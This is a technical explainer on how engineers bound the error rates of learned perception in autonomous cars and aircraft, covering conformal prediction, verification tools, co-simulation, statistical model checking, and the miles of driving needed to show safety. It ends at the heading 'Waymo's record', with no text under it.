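An error rate isn't enough for a braking controller that also needs to know how far a reported position may be from the true one. Conformal prediction turns past errors into such a margin. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, stress that it requires no assumptions about the predictor or about the shape of the error distribution. For a margin that covers the next pedestrian with a probability of 95%, engineers could proceed as follows:

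1. They run the finished detector on images of 39 pedestrians that it didn't see in training, and measure the distance between each reported position and the true one.
2. They sort the 39 errors. The five largest are 44, 47, 52, 63 and 90 centimetres.
3. They compute the rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 39 and ε = 0.05, this is 40 × 0.95 = 38.
4. They take the 38th smallest error, 63 centimetres, as the margin. The controller then allows for the next pedestrian to be anywhere within 63 centimetres of the reported position.

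If the new pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 39, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the sorted list. It has a 38/40, or 95%, chance of being among the lowest 38 and therefore within the margin. The rule needs at least 19 pedestrians for 95% coverage, because with fewer the rank would exceed the number of pedestrians. It needs 999 for 99.9% coverage and almost a billion for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, so ruling out rare failures with conformal prediction still takes a very large sample.

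The 95% is an average over the choice of both the next pedestrian and the 39, but engineers who use the same margin for the life of the car draw the 39 only once. The margin will cover less than 95% of future pedestrians in 41% of draws, and less than 90% in 9% of draws.

For a guarantee about one fixed sample, the engineers need a confidence 1 − δ here too. Lindemann and Deshmukh describe a correction, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, that replaces 1 − ε in the rank by

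1 − ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 95% coverage with δ = 0.001, this takes more than 1,400 pedestrians. An exact calculation with the beta distribution needs only 135 if the engineers use the largest error as the margin. The calculation is the same as for an error-free test, except that an "error" now means a position outside the margin.

The margin also comes with no guarantee for a particular pedestrian or kind of weather. If 95% of pedestrians appear in clear weather and 5% in fog, a margin that holds for 97% of those in clear weather and only 57% of those in fog still has 95% coverage overall.

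A missed pedestrian has no reported position and so no distance error. If the engineers leave out such cases, the margin covers only pedestrians whom the detector finds. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts where moving objects will be, assigns an infinite error to a missing prediction. This is the right choice for safety, but it means that a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians, as the requirements of Borg and colleagues allow, would have an infinite margin at 95% coverage with any sample of reasonable size. Taylor and colleagues met a similar limit when they tried to cap the miss rate in bad weather. Their detector missed between 11 and 18% of the objects even at its lowest threshold, so no threshold could guarantee a lower miss rate.

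### A sampled margin inside a proof

A proof about a control loop needs a limit on measurement errors, and conformal prediction can supply one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and a second, with two layers of 16 neurons, sets the thrust. Geng and colleagues blurred the images to imitate poor conditions and recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each.

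They treated each run as one sample and scored it by its largest error, because the errors within a run are related. Calibrating each step separately would have required 99.94% coverage at every step to guarantee 95% over the whole run, and therefore at least 1,799 runs. They used 500 runs to divide the valley into regions with different error levels and 1,500 to calculate a margin for each region. A reachability tool then computed every state the car could reach if the errors stayed within the margins.

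With seven regions, the margins held throughout 95.2% of 2,000 fresh runs. Across all the numbers of regions tested, the figure ranged from 94.7% to 96.1%. Values slightly below 95% are consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over calibration samples. The reachable sets were about a fifth narrower than with the best earlier method, which varies the margin by time instead of position, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. The sets contain every state the car can reach from the starting range if the margins hold. The overall guarantee is still statistical, because the margins may fail and the car may leave the sets in one run out of twenty.

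Engineers can also sample the behaviour of other drivers. In *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, Lee, Han and Chung (2026) use recorded accelerations to calculate how hard the car in front is likely to brake, and limit the following car's acceleration accordingly. On average, the limit was 5.90 m/s² higher than under a worst-case assumption. In 10,000 simulated trials, each with a new calibration sample, 99.97% met the safety criterion, although the method guaranteed only 85%.

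This margin of safety requires far more data. Suppose the car must stay safe for 50 steps with a probability of 95%. Each step can then have a failure probability of at most about 0.1%. At 85% confidence, the Hoeffding correction that Lee and colleagues use requires roughly 2.8 million recorded accelerations, while the exact calculation would require about 5,700.

The simulation also drew the acceleration of the car in front independently at every step, as the theorem assumes. A real driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later, so several steps of hard braking in a row are much more likely on a road than in the simulation. The good result therefore doesn't show that the guarantee would hold on real roads.

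### Sampling where exact verification fails

The verifier NNV uses conformal prediction for networks that are too large for exact analysis. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the newest version does this. The tool trains a small network to imitate the large one and computes a set that contains all the outputs the small one can produce for the inputs in question. It then runs both networks on random inputs, uses conformal prediction to bound the difference between their outputs, and enlarges the set by that amount. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, NNV reports the property as verified.

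Tumlin and colleagues tested this on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the verification competition. They randomly picked three of its 72 properties, each of which lets input values change by up to 1/255. NNV verified all three, each in 111 to 132 seconds. With at least 99.9% confidence, the computed set contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of random inputs. Each property took 9,230 calibration samples, the number the beta distribution gives if one sample may fall outside the set.

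In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) applied related methods to networks that label every pixel of an image. They used 8,000 samples for each of three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, but only 921 for a network with 66 million because they asked for 99% coverage there instead of 99.9%.

The inputs in both studies are random variations within a set that the testers chose, not images from the operational profile, so the 99.9% isn't a success rate on the road. It also doesn't replace a robustness proof, because robustness must hold for every small change. If one in 100,000 changes leads to a wrong output, 9,230 random samples have a 91% chance of missing every such change. Tumlin and colleagues state that their set may omit some outputs. An attacker would search for the inputs that produce those outputs. *On the Limits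 of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that the omitted outputs can lie far from the rest, so even a wide margin around the set might not include them.

### Where the assumptions fail

The sample sizes for error rates assume independent samples. Conformal prediction in its basic form needs only exchangeable ones, meaning that every order of the samples is equally likely. Consecutive camera images satisfy neither assumption. At ten images a second, 38,000 images cover little more than an hour of driving. In an extreme case, each pedestrian appears in 20 images and the detector gets either all 20 right or all 20 wrong. Then 688 images without an error show only about 34 pedestrians, and the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 18%. The testers can avoid this by counting each pedestrian as one sample, much as Geng and colleagues counted each run, but then have to record 20 times as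 many images.

The samples must also come from the true operational profile, so images from a simulator support only a claim about that simulator. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to adjust the box that a detector draws around a runway. The guarantee can hold only for landings that resemble the calibration images.

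Wrong labels can hide errors, especially if people and the detector fail on the same images. Suppose the labellers overlook 1% of pedestrians because those pedestrians wear dark clothing, and the detector misses the same ones. The test then shows no errors, and a larger sample only makes the testers more confident in a false result. In general, err can be as large as the measured rate of disagreement with the labels plus the labels' own error rate. A claim of 10⁻⁶ would therefore need labels that are wrong less than once in a million, which is hard to achieve with human labellers who spend ten seconds on each image.

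The last assumption is that nobody used the test to choose or improve the model. Suppose engineers test 1,000 versions of a detector, all with an error rate just above 1%, on 688 fresh images each. The chance that at least one version passes is 63%. If the engineers know in advance that they will test 1,000 versions, they can divide δ by 1,000, which raises the sample to 1,375 images. They can then use the same images for every version. But if they retrain the detector after looking at its errors, the new version wasn't among the 1,000, so they need new images.

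Blohm extends the idea to an unlimited number of claims about one system. A single large sample can support every specification in a chosen class that the sample doesn't contradict. The required sample size depends on the complexity of the class, measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, and not on the system. This helps engineers find out from the data which specifications a system meets, for example how confident a network has to be before its answers are robust.

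### Repairs for a changing profile

Weather breaks exchangeability because, as Taylor and colleagues note, it lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration sample. If engineers know how the profile has changed, they can weight their samples to match. When the share of foggy images rises from 5% to 30%, each foggy image counts six times and each clear one 0.74 times. Because the few foggy images count so heavily, 1,000 weighted images are only about as informative as 430 drawn from the new profile.

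Engineers who don't know what has changed can give more weight to samples that seem similar to the current situation. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment with sudden changes in artificial data, where this weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. However, the guarantee then includes a penalty for the remaining difference between the calibration data and the new data, and in practice nobody knows how large that penalty is.

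Adaptive methods adjust the margin while the system is running. For 95% coverage, a car could widen its margin by 19 centimetres whenever a pedestrian turns out to be outside it, and narrow it by 1 centimetre otherwise. Over a long drive, the increases and decreases must roughly cancel out, so there can be only about one failure for every 19 successes. The guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even in changing weather, as long as the errors have an upper limit.

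But the car has to learn the pedestrian's true position soon after each estimate, which it often can't. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. Suppose the margin is 63 centimetres when the car enters fog and the errors jump to 150 centimetres. The margin stays too narrow for five images in a row, and at 70 km/h the car travels almost 10 metres in that time.

Worst-case methods allow in advance for a shift of bounded size, as the certificates of Weber and colleagues do for error rates. If engineers measure the shift by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two profiles assign to any event, coverage can fall by at most this distance. To guarantee 95% coverage under a shift of up to 0.03, engineers can calibrate for 98%, which takes at least 49 samples instead of 19 and usually a wider margin. But the change from 5% to 30% fog is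 a distance of 0.25, so a margin with 95% coverage is guaranteed to keep only 70%. This method cannot guarantee 95% after such a change, because engineers would have to calibrate for 120%.

Calibrating separately for each condition avoids these penalties but requires a separate sample for each one. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five groups of pedestrians make 60 combinations. To claim an error rate of at most 1% in all 60, with an overall δ of 0.001, the testers need 1,095 images per combination, or 65,700 in total, and the system must make no errors on any of them. Software could generate thousands of images of children in fog at night, but a fleet of test cars might need years to record enough real ones.

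## What can testing and co-simulation show before deployment?

Testers who can generate as many images as they like still have to decide which ones to generate and when to stop. For conventional programs, they can use coverage to guide both choices. A test can't reveal a fault in a line of code it doesn't run, so testers add tests until they have run every line, or tried every outcome of every decision in the code. Researchers adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the proportion of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input.

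A later, stricter version divides the range of outputs each neuron had during training into sections and requires the tests to reach every section. Another adapts the criterion for the most critical aircraft software, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions.

All these measures assume that neuron activations represent what the network does. In a program, a branch usually corresponds to a choice the programmer had in mind, such as whether to brake, but a single neuron seldom has such a clear meaning. In a network with 300 neurons, two inputs are enough for full neuron coverage if each turns on a different half of the neurons. That leaves almost all of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns untested. If the detector misses a child, the image may have activated only neurons that images of adults had already activated, but in a new combination.

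Bensalem and colleagues consider the correlation between coverage and defects weak, so higher coverage need not reveal more faults, but they cite no measurements. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report a similar view from a research seminar: neural coverage, accuracy and the diversity of test inputs all give limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. These are expert judgements rather than experimental results, but the argument about activation patterns supports them. Coverage can still help testers generate varied inputs, which can expose several kinds of defect, including backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a network to make it give wrong answers.

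### Realistic test images

Testers can raise coverage with images that no camera would record, such as random patterns, but a failure on such an image may not matter. In distribution-aware testing, they avoid these images by training a generative model, often a variational autoencoder, on the detector's training images. The autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Testers can then change the numbers to produce new images that still look realistic. They can also use the model to estimate how probable each test image is and discard the improbable ones.

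Some of Bensalem's co-authors developed a method that applies this idea at two levels. A generative model keeps the features of a test image realistic, and a measure of perceived image quality limits changes to individual pixels. Bensalem and colleagues think distribution-aware tests find more meaningful faults, which helps engineers repair the network, but don't give a deterministic guarantee.

The learned model also has the same gaps as its training images. If hardly any of those images show children in fog, the model may assign a low probability to a realistic image of a child in fog, and the testers would then discard one of the tests they need most.

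If testers search for a week and find no pedestrian the detector misses, they know only that it was right on the images they tried. A typical search changes an image in small steps, each chosen to lower the detector's confidence as much as possible. It can get stuck where small changes hardly affect the confidence, even if a larger change would make the detector fail. The testers also can't use the search to calculate a statistical bound on the detector's failure rate, because it doesn't choose images at random.

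### Simulating the car in parts

Testing a network alone also doesn't show whether its errors affect how well the whole system performs. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compares two neural networks in a system that uses a camera to steer an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. One network had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line, and the other made large errors further out on the opposite side. In a flight simulator, both kept the aircraft on course satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors.

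To test the car with the pedestrian detector in this way, engineers need to simulate the traffic, the camera and the car's motion. Different teams usually build these simulators with different tools. Co-simulation runs them together and exchanges data between them at set times. One step of 0.1 seconds could go as follows:

1. The traffic simulator moves the pedestrians and sends their positions to the camera simulator.
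2. The camera simulator draws the image that the car's camera would record.
3. The real detector processes this image and sends the pedestrians' positions to the real braking controller.
4. The vehicle simulator calculates how the car responds to the brakes and sends its new speed to the traffic simulator.

A program called the master algorithm copies the data from one simulator to the next and tells each of them how far to advance.

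The simulators need a common interface for this, usually the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a free standard. According to Modelica Association's *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models*, more than 280 tools support it. An engineer exports a model as a ZIP file containing the code to run it and a description of its inputs and outputs. In FMI's co-simulation mode, the file also includes the model's solver, the code that moves it forward in time. The master sets the inputs, calls a function to advance the model by one step, and reads the outputs. A brake manufacturer can therefore supply a model without revealing how the brake works.

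The current version, FMI 3.0, was released in 2022 and added clocks that control the timing of events more exactly and a data type for complex sensor data (Modelica Association, 2022). The standard has not specified the master algorithm since Modelica Association's *FMI for CoSimulation v1.0*, so two teams can couple identical models in different ways and get different results.

### Errors from the coupling

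A simulator receives no information about how its inputs change between exchanges, so the simplest solution is to hold them constant until the next one. *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* (Kyllingstad, 2025) analyses what happens when one simulator sends a speed to another and both use it to calculate a position.

Suppose the speed changes steadily from v to v + Δv during a step of length h. The sender moves the object by hv + hΔv/2. The receiver still uses the old speed, so it moves the object by only hv. Over many equal steps, the difference between the receiver's position and the sender's grows to

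drift = h · (v_start − v_end) / 2

If a car brakes from 70 km/h to a stop and the time steps are 0.1 seconds long, the traffic simulator places it 0.97 metres further along the road than the vehicle simulator does. If the vehicle simulator shows the car stopping half a metre short of a pedestrian, the traffic simulator therefore shows a collision.

With steps of 0.01 seconds, the drift is only about 10 centimetres. *Convergence of explicitly coupled Simulation Tools (Cosimulations)* (2017) gives the general rule that the coupling error shrinks in proportion to the step length when inputs are held constant, and in proportion to the square of the step length when the simulators extrapolate them linearly.

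To save computing time, some master algorithms use short steps only when needed. Kyllingstad shows that this can increase the drift. Suppose the car starts from rest, accelerates to 70 km/h and brakes to a stop. With equal steps throughout, the drift from braking cancels the drift from accelerating. But if the master switches from 0.1-second to 0.01-second steps when braking begins, braking cancels only a tenth of the earlier drift, and the two positions end up almost 0.9 metres apart. Engineers can largely avoid this by sending the acceleration along with the speed, or by calculating the position in one simulator and sending it to the others.

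Co-simulation can also miss short events when its time steps are too long. *Automatic integration of SystemC in the FMI standard for Software-defined Vehicle design* (2025) gives an example with an interrupt, a signal that requires a processor's immediate attention. The co-simulation detected the interrupt with 5-millisecond steps but missed it with 20-millisecond steps.

The detector's computing time is another source of error, because the simulated clock can stop while it processes an image. If the real detector takes 80 milliseconds, a car at 70 km/h travels 1.6 metres in that time. Engineers can add the delay to the simulation or connect the car's actual computer to it (hardware-in-the-loop testing).

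### The FOCETA development process

FOCETA, an EU research project, combined co-simulation with tests and proofs about the network in a single development process. Bensalem and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Engineers collect, clean and label the data.
2. They train the network.
3. They search for inputs on which the network decides wrongly, which is called falsification. They also examine the reasons for its decisions and look for any that conflict with human perception, such as detecting a pedestrian by the zebra crossing. The two activities help each other, since a wrong decision needs an explanation and a strange explanation suggests where to look for wrong decisions.
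4. If neither activity finds an error, they attempt formal verification.
5. They use the failures they have found to improve the network, by generating additional data or changing the training.
6. They deploy the network with runtime monitors. From the data recorded in operation, they estimate how likely the system is to run without failure, for example during the next hour.
7. They use failures and unfamiliar situations from operation to revise the requirements, the data and the network.

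Leaving formal verification until step 4 makes sense, because a proof attempt takes a lot of computation and ordinary tests can find many failures with less. But proofs and test results for a network do not automatically apply after it is retrained. FOCETA developed a way to check whether two networks give similar outputs for the same inputs. Even if the old and retrained networks do, a guarantee about the old one may depend on details that differ in the new one.

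Bensalem and colleagues regard these steps as a way to improve the network until it stops improving. They don't claim that the steps produce a provable guarantee, and they propose a separate statistical method for that.

### What the case studies found

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the project's main case study, a car that parks itself. The car drives through a simulated car park at up to 2.8 metres per second (10 km/h) and can brake at 7 m/s², so it stops within 0.56 metres once the brakes are fully on. In the test scenario, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars. The nearer one can hide the other, who then steps in front of the car. The safety goal is that the car never hits a pedestrian while it is moving.

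*OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023) describes how a search-based testing tool of the same name looked for collisions in simulations of emergency braking when a hidden pedestrian starts to cross. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking. It scores each run on the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and on the car's speed at that moment. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the runs with small distances and high speeds, changes their values slightly, and simulates the new versions. A run counts as critical if the distance reaches zero while the car is still moving.

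About 30% of the tests that the search generated for the parking system were critical. The search concentrates on dangerous situations, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the car would hit somebody. In repeated simulations, the car never came within half a metre of the first pedestrian and hit the second only if that pedestrian was a child. This gave the engineers a specific weakness to address, which is more useful to them than an average collision rate.

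A search of this kind can also miss a failure. In one of the tests that Sorokin and colleagues describe, the pedestrian's speed ranges from 0.5 to 3 m/s, the car's from 1 to 22 m/s, and the distance from 0 to 60 metres. If the brakes failed to prevent a collision only within a region spanning 0.1 m/s in the pedestrian's speed, 0.5 m/s in the car's speed and 1 metre in the distance, that region would be one 63,000th of the search space, and 1,000 random tests would have a 98% chance of missing it. The evolutionary algorithm does better only if the scores get worse near the region and so guide the search towards it.

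The engineers also changed how they trained the parking system's detector. Detectors usually get a high score for a predicted box that overlaps well with the true one, even if part of the pedestrian is outside it. Suppose the score is the width the two boxes share divided by the total width they cover, and a pedestrian is 60 centimetres wide. A box of the right width that is 10 centimetres too far to the left scores 0.71. A 90-centimetre box that contains the whole pedestrian is safer but scores only 0.67. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a term to the training objective that measures how much of the true box the predicted one covers. In experiments, including some with real driving images, this significantly reduced unsafe predictions while accuracy remained good. Esen and Liao found the same pattern with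 simulated images of the car park.

The detector usually failed to recognise animals because its training images contained none. A runtime monitor detected the problem and triggered a safety mechanism that stopped the car. Esen and Liao propose collecting images of animals and retraining the detector, but report no results from doing so.

*A Digital Twin prototype for traffic sign recognition* (AbdElSalam, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes another FOCETA test, which coupled four programs: a detailed model of a car's motion, a simulated road with a camera, a steering controller, and a module in which a neural network reads speed-limit signs and a conventional controller adjusts the speed. The paper gives only successful examples, in which the car recognises two signs and stays in its lane on a sharp bend.

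The project also checked recorded runs of this system against formal requirements and did find violations, which occurred when a new sign lowered the speed limit and when the car's speed oscillated around a new limit. One requirement was that the car must never exceed the current limit, but no car can slow down instantly when the limit drops. In such a case, engineers should correct the requirement before concluding that the controller is at fault. When the project added weather effects and camera defects, the sign detector worked despite small ones but not with large scratches or a lot of snow in the image.

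In the other main case study, the engineers built a test bench for a controller that supplies an anaesthetic during surgery, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's official summary of the project. Clinical trials were outside the project's scope, so the engineers replaced the patient with a computer model whose characteristics, such as age and weight, could be adjusted. The anaesthetist would still make the final decision about each dose.

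### From simulated runs to probabilities

A search finds failures, but engineers also want to know how likely failures are. Statistical model checking estimates this probability from random runs. The simulator repeats a scenario with new random values for the pedestrian's speed, the weather and the sensor noise, and a program checks each run against a formal requirement. Testers then count the violations and calculate a bound on the probability of a violation as they would for single images, with each complete run as one sample. The simulator can make the runs independent, which testers can't do on real roads.

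Showing that failures are rare still takes a very large number of runs. In He and Schumann's real-time aircraft simulation, each trip down the runway took about three minutes. At this speed, a single computer would need 14 days to show that the failure probability is at most 10⁻³, with δ = 0.001 and no failure in any run. For 10⁻⁶ it would need 39 years, and for 10⁻⁹ about 39,000 years.

Testers can use fewer runs with a sequential test, which sets the stopping rules in advance. Suppose they want to decide whether the failure probability is 1% or 0.1%, with at most about a 0.1% chance of error in either case. A test with a fixed number of runs needs almost 2,000. The sequential probability ratio test, a standard method, lets them accept 0.1% after 764 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 255 runs. If the true probability is 0.1%, they need about 1,000 runs on average.

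He and Schumann reduced the number of runs in a different way. They fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next run, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This gives engineers a detailed map of the boundary from relatively few simulations. But the model only predicts what happens between the simulated points, so the map may miss a small unsafe region elsewhere.

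Importance sampling can save far more simulation runs when engineers know what leads to a failure. They make the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correct the result for this change. If a run x has probability density p(x) under real conditions and q(x) in the simulation, a collision in that run counts as p(x)/q(x) collisions instead of one.

Suppose a collision happens only if a pedestrian steps out very close to the car and the detector misses that person for half a second. These events are independent, and each has a probability of one in 1,000, so the collision probability is 10⁻⁶. The testers raise both probabilities to one half. A quarter of the runs now end in a collision, and each collision has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶. If runs without a collision count as zero, the average over all runs is 10⁻⁶, which matches the original probability.

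To estimate this probability with a standard error of 10%, ordinary simulation needs about 100 million runs, but importance sampling needs 300. At three minutes per run, that is 570 years compared with 15 hours. This speed-up of more than 300,000-fold is a best case, because the testers in this example know exactly how collisions happen.

If the testers have overlooked another cause of collisions, their estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose low sun also causes a collision in one run in 100,000. The testers haven't made low sun more common, so their 300 runs have only a 0.3% chance of including such a collision. They would almost certainly report a probability of about 10⁻⁶, although the true probability is eleven times as high, and their data would not reveal the error.

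Multilevel splitting needs less knowledge of the causes. Testers define stages on the way to a collision, such as a gap below 10 metres, then below 3 metres, then zero. They run 1,000 simulations, save the state of each one that reaches the first stage, and restart from those states with new random events until they have 1,000 runs again. If 1% of the runs reach the next stage in each round, three rounds are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁶. Bensalem and colleagues mention that the technique has also been used on a single network to estimate how likely a small random change to an image is to cause a wrong answer.

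### The gap between simulation and reality

All of these methods estimate the probability of a collision in the simulator, which can differ from the real probability because the simulated images, people or brakes differ from the real ones. In FOCETA's parking study, the engineers trained and tested the detector on images from the same simulator. If that simulator doesn't draw reflections on a wet floor, the test results provide little evidence of how well the detector would handle them. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photo-realistic image isn't necessarily a real one. They call for a rigorous argument that the gap between simulated and real data has been closed, but don't explain how to make it.

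Engineers can measure parts of the gap between simulation and reality separately. They can compare simulated braking distances with those measured on a test track. They can also rebuild a real street in the simulator and run the detector on real and simulated images of the same scene. They need to compare which pedestrians the detector misses as well as the average miss rates, because it could miss 5% in both sets but not the same ones. The simulator would then be a poor guide to which situations are dangerous.

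For the whole car, engineers can repeat simulated scenarios on a test track, with dummies as pedestrians. If both sets of scenarios come from the same operational profile, then

P(real collision) ≤ P(simulated collision) + P(real collision that the simulator did not predict)

Simulation can make the first term on the right very small, but bounding the second requires real tests. If 688 real repetitions produce no unpredicted collision, the second term is at most 1% with δ = 0.001. Even if the collision probability in the simulator has been shown to be at most 10⁻⁶, the bound for the real car is slightly above 1%. The engineers could have obtained almost the same result from the 688 real tests alone, provided none of them ended in a collision.

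Simulation helps more when failures are common enough to measure. Suppose the real car fails in 5% of difficult scenarios, and the simulator gives the wrong outcome in 1% of those scenarios. The engineers can estimate the simulated failure rate precisely from many simulated runs and use real tests only to estimate the difference between the simulated and real rates. For the same precision, they need about a fifth as many real tests as without the simulator.

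To claim a much lower failure probability, engineers have to limit the gap between simulation and reality by some means other than counting real collisions. For braking, they can rely on well-understood physics and many measurements. For perception, they can leave out the simulated images and feed the simulator errors that the detector made on real roads. The recorded errors must represent those the detector will make in future. They must also keep their original timing, since several misses in a row are more dangerous than the same number spread over an hour.

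Running the same tests in several simulators can reveal results that depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies this idea to lane keeping, using a search that varies the shape of the road and measures how far the car strays from the centre line. If the car leaves its lane in only one simulator, the cause may be that simulator's physics or graphics. Agreement between simulators is only limited evidence that a result would hold on a real road, because they may all leave out the same thing.

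Engineers can also learn the simulator from recorded drives. This learned world simulator is a neural network that generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the car's actions. Its images can look more like real recordings than hand-built graphics do. But it is a learned model without a complete specification, so engineers face the same problem as with the detector. If a generated pedestrian fades away between two images and the detector stops reporting that person, the test shows a fault in the simulator, not in the detector. Errors can also build up, because each generated image becomes an input for the next. A learned simulator is least reliable in situations that are rare in the recordings, which are often the ones engineers most want to simulate.

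## How much operating experience would show that a system is safe enough?

A system in use meets real pedestrians, weather and roads, so engineers who study its record don't have to account for differences between simulation and reality. But showing that failures are rare enough takes an enormous amount of operation. The rule for error-free tests, n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, applies to hours as well as images. Suppose an aircraft system may fail catastrophically at most once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need ln(20) × 10⁹ hours, or about three billion hours, without such a failure. A single aircraft flying continuously would take 342,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years.

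Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, and so did Littlewood and Strigini separately. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements so strict that failure-free testing alone cannot feasibly show that a system meets them.

A long run without failure also supports only weak predictions. Suppose an observer has almost no prior opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failure. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failure is then about t/(t + s). After a year without failure, the system has about a 50% chance of running for another year without failure and about a 1% chance of running for another 99 years.

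### RAND's 275 million miles

Cars have a less extreme target than aircraft if the aim is only to match human drivers. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher:

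3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

To show that they are as safe as human drivers, a hundred cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that they are ten times as safe would take 2.75 billion miles. One death during the test would raise the requirement for matching the human rate to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million.

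The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same small risk, independently of every other mile. It also leaves out what engineers knew about the car before the test.

### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian inference can include such knowledge. An assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test and updates these probabilities with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates. If the test produces few failures or none, arbitrary details of the initial distribution can decide the conclusion.

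Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor makes two statements:

- With confidence θ, the rate of fatal events is at most ε, the engineering goal.
- The rate is certainly no lower than some tiny number, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

Many distributions fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. If the test is free of fatalities, the worst case has only two possibilities. Either the car's rate is exactly ε, or it is just above the required bound p, which makes the car as hard as possible to tell from a safe one. After n miles, the odds that the car is safe are

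θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(p − ε))

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising them to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, the odds must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The method requires about the same distance as RAND's when θ = 0.49.

So most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile claim comes from the prior. An assessor who started with 95% confidence wouldn't need any test driving. θ = 0.9 is a bold belief because it means being 90% sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could support this belief with simple safety subsystems that have no learned parts and can be verified with established methods. They concede that justifying beliefs this strong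 needs more research.

If a single fatality occurs, the same method raises the requirement for matching human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst case now assumes that a car that met its goal would have a rate of fatal events at the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, so one fatality is overwhelming evidence that the car missed the goal. Zhao and colleagues chose this limit as an illustration. With a limit of 10⁻¹¹, the requirement falls to about 710 million miles.

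The method is more practical for less ambitious claims. Suppose a farm or factory vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and the goal is once in 10,000. The same 90% prior reduces the required distance to less than 1,000 miles, from about 3,000 without it.

### Miles that are not independent

One failure can make the next more likely, for example when a sudden storm confuses a car for several miles. Failures can also spread across a fleet that runs the same software. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an apparent case in April 2026, when robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seemed to follow.

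*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for dependence between miles by adding a second unknown. The model uses the probability x that a given mile includes a failure and the probability λ that a failure on one mile is followed by a failure on the next. The miles are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. If λ = 1, the car fails either on every mile or on none, so a failure-free record of any length provides almost no evidence about x.

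Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car meets a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile. The assessor assigns 9% probability to a rate of 10⁻⁸ with independent failures, and the remaining 1% to the same rate with completely clustered failures. After a billion miles without a fatal event, confidence that the car meets the goal rises to almost 99%, but after 50 billion it falls to 38%. A car that just met the goal would have had about five fatal events by then, so a record of none is suspicious. Perhaps the roads were unusually easy, or the testers overlooked some failures.

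Nobody will drive 50 billion test miles soon, so this decline matters less than the limit that clustering puts on confidence. If all of the assessor's 10% doubt were about clustered failures, confidence could never exceed 90%, however far the car drove. Salako and Zhao also found that an assessor can eventually be more confident after seeing a few isolated failures than after seeing none, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Confidence doesn't decline in this way for a system that may have no faults, such as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, because a system without faults would produce a perfect record. Salako and Zhao don't expect driving software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults.

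### Waymo's record

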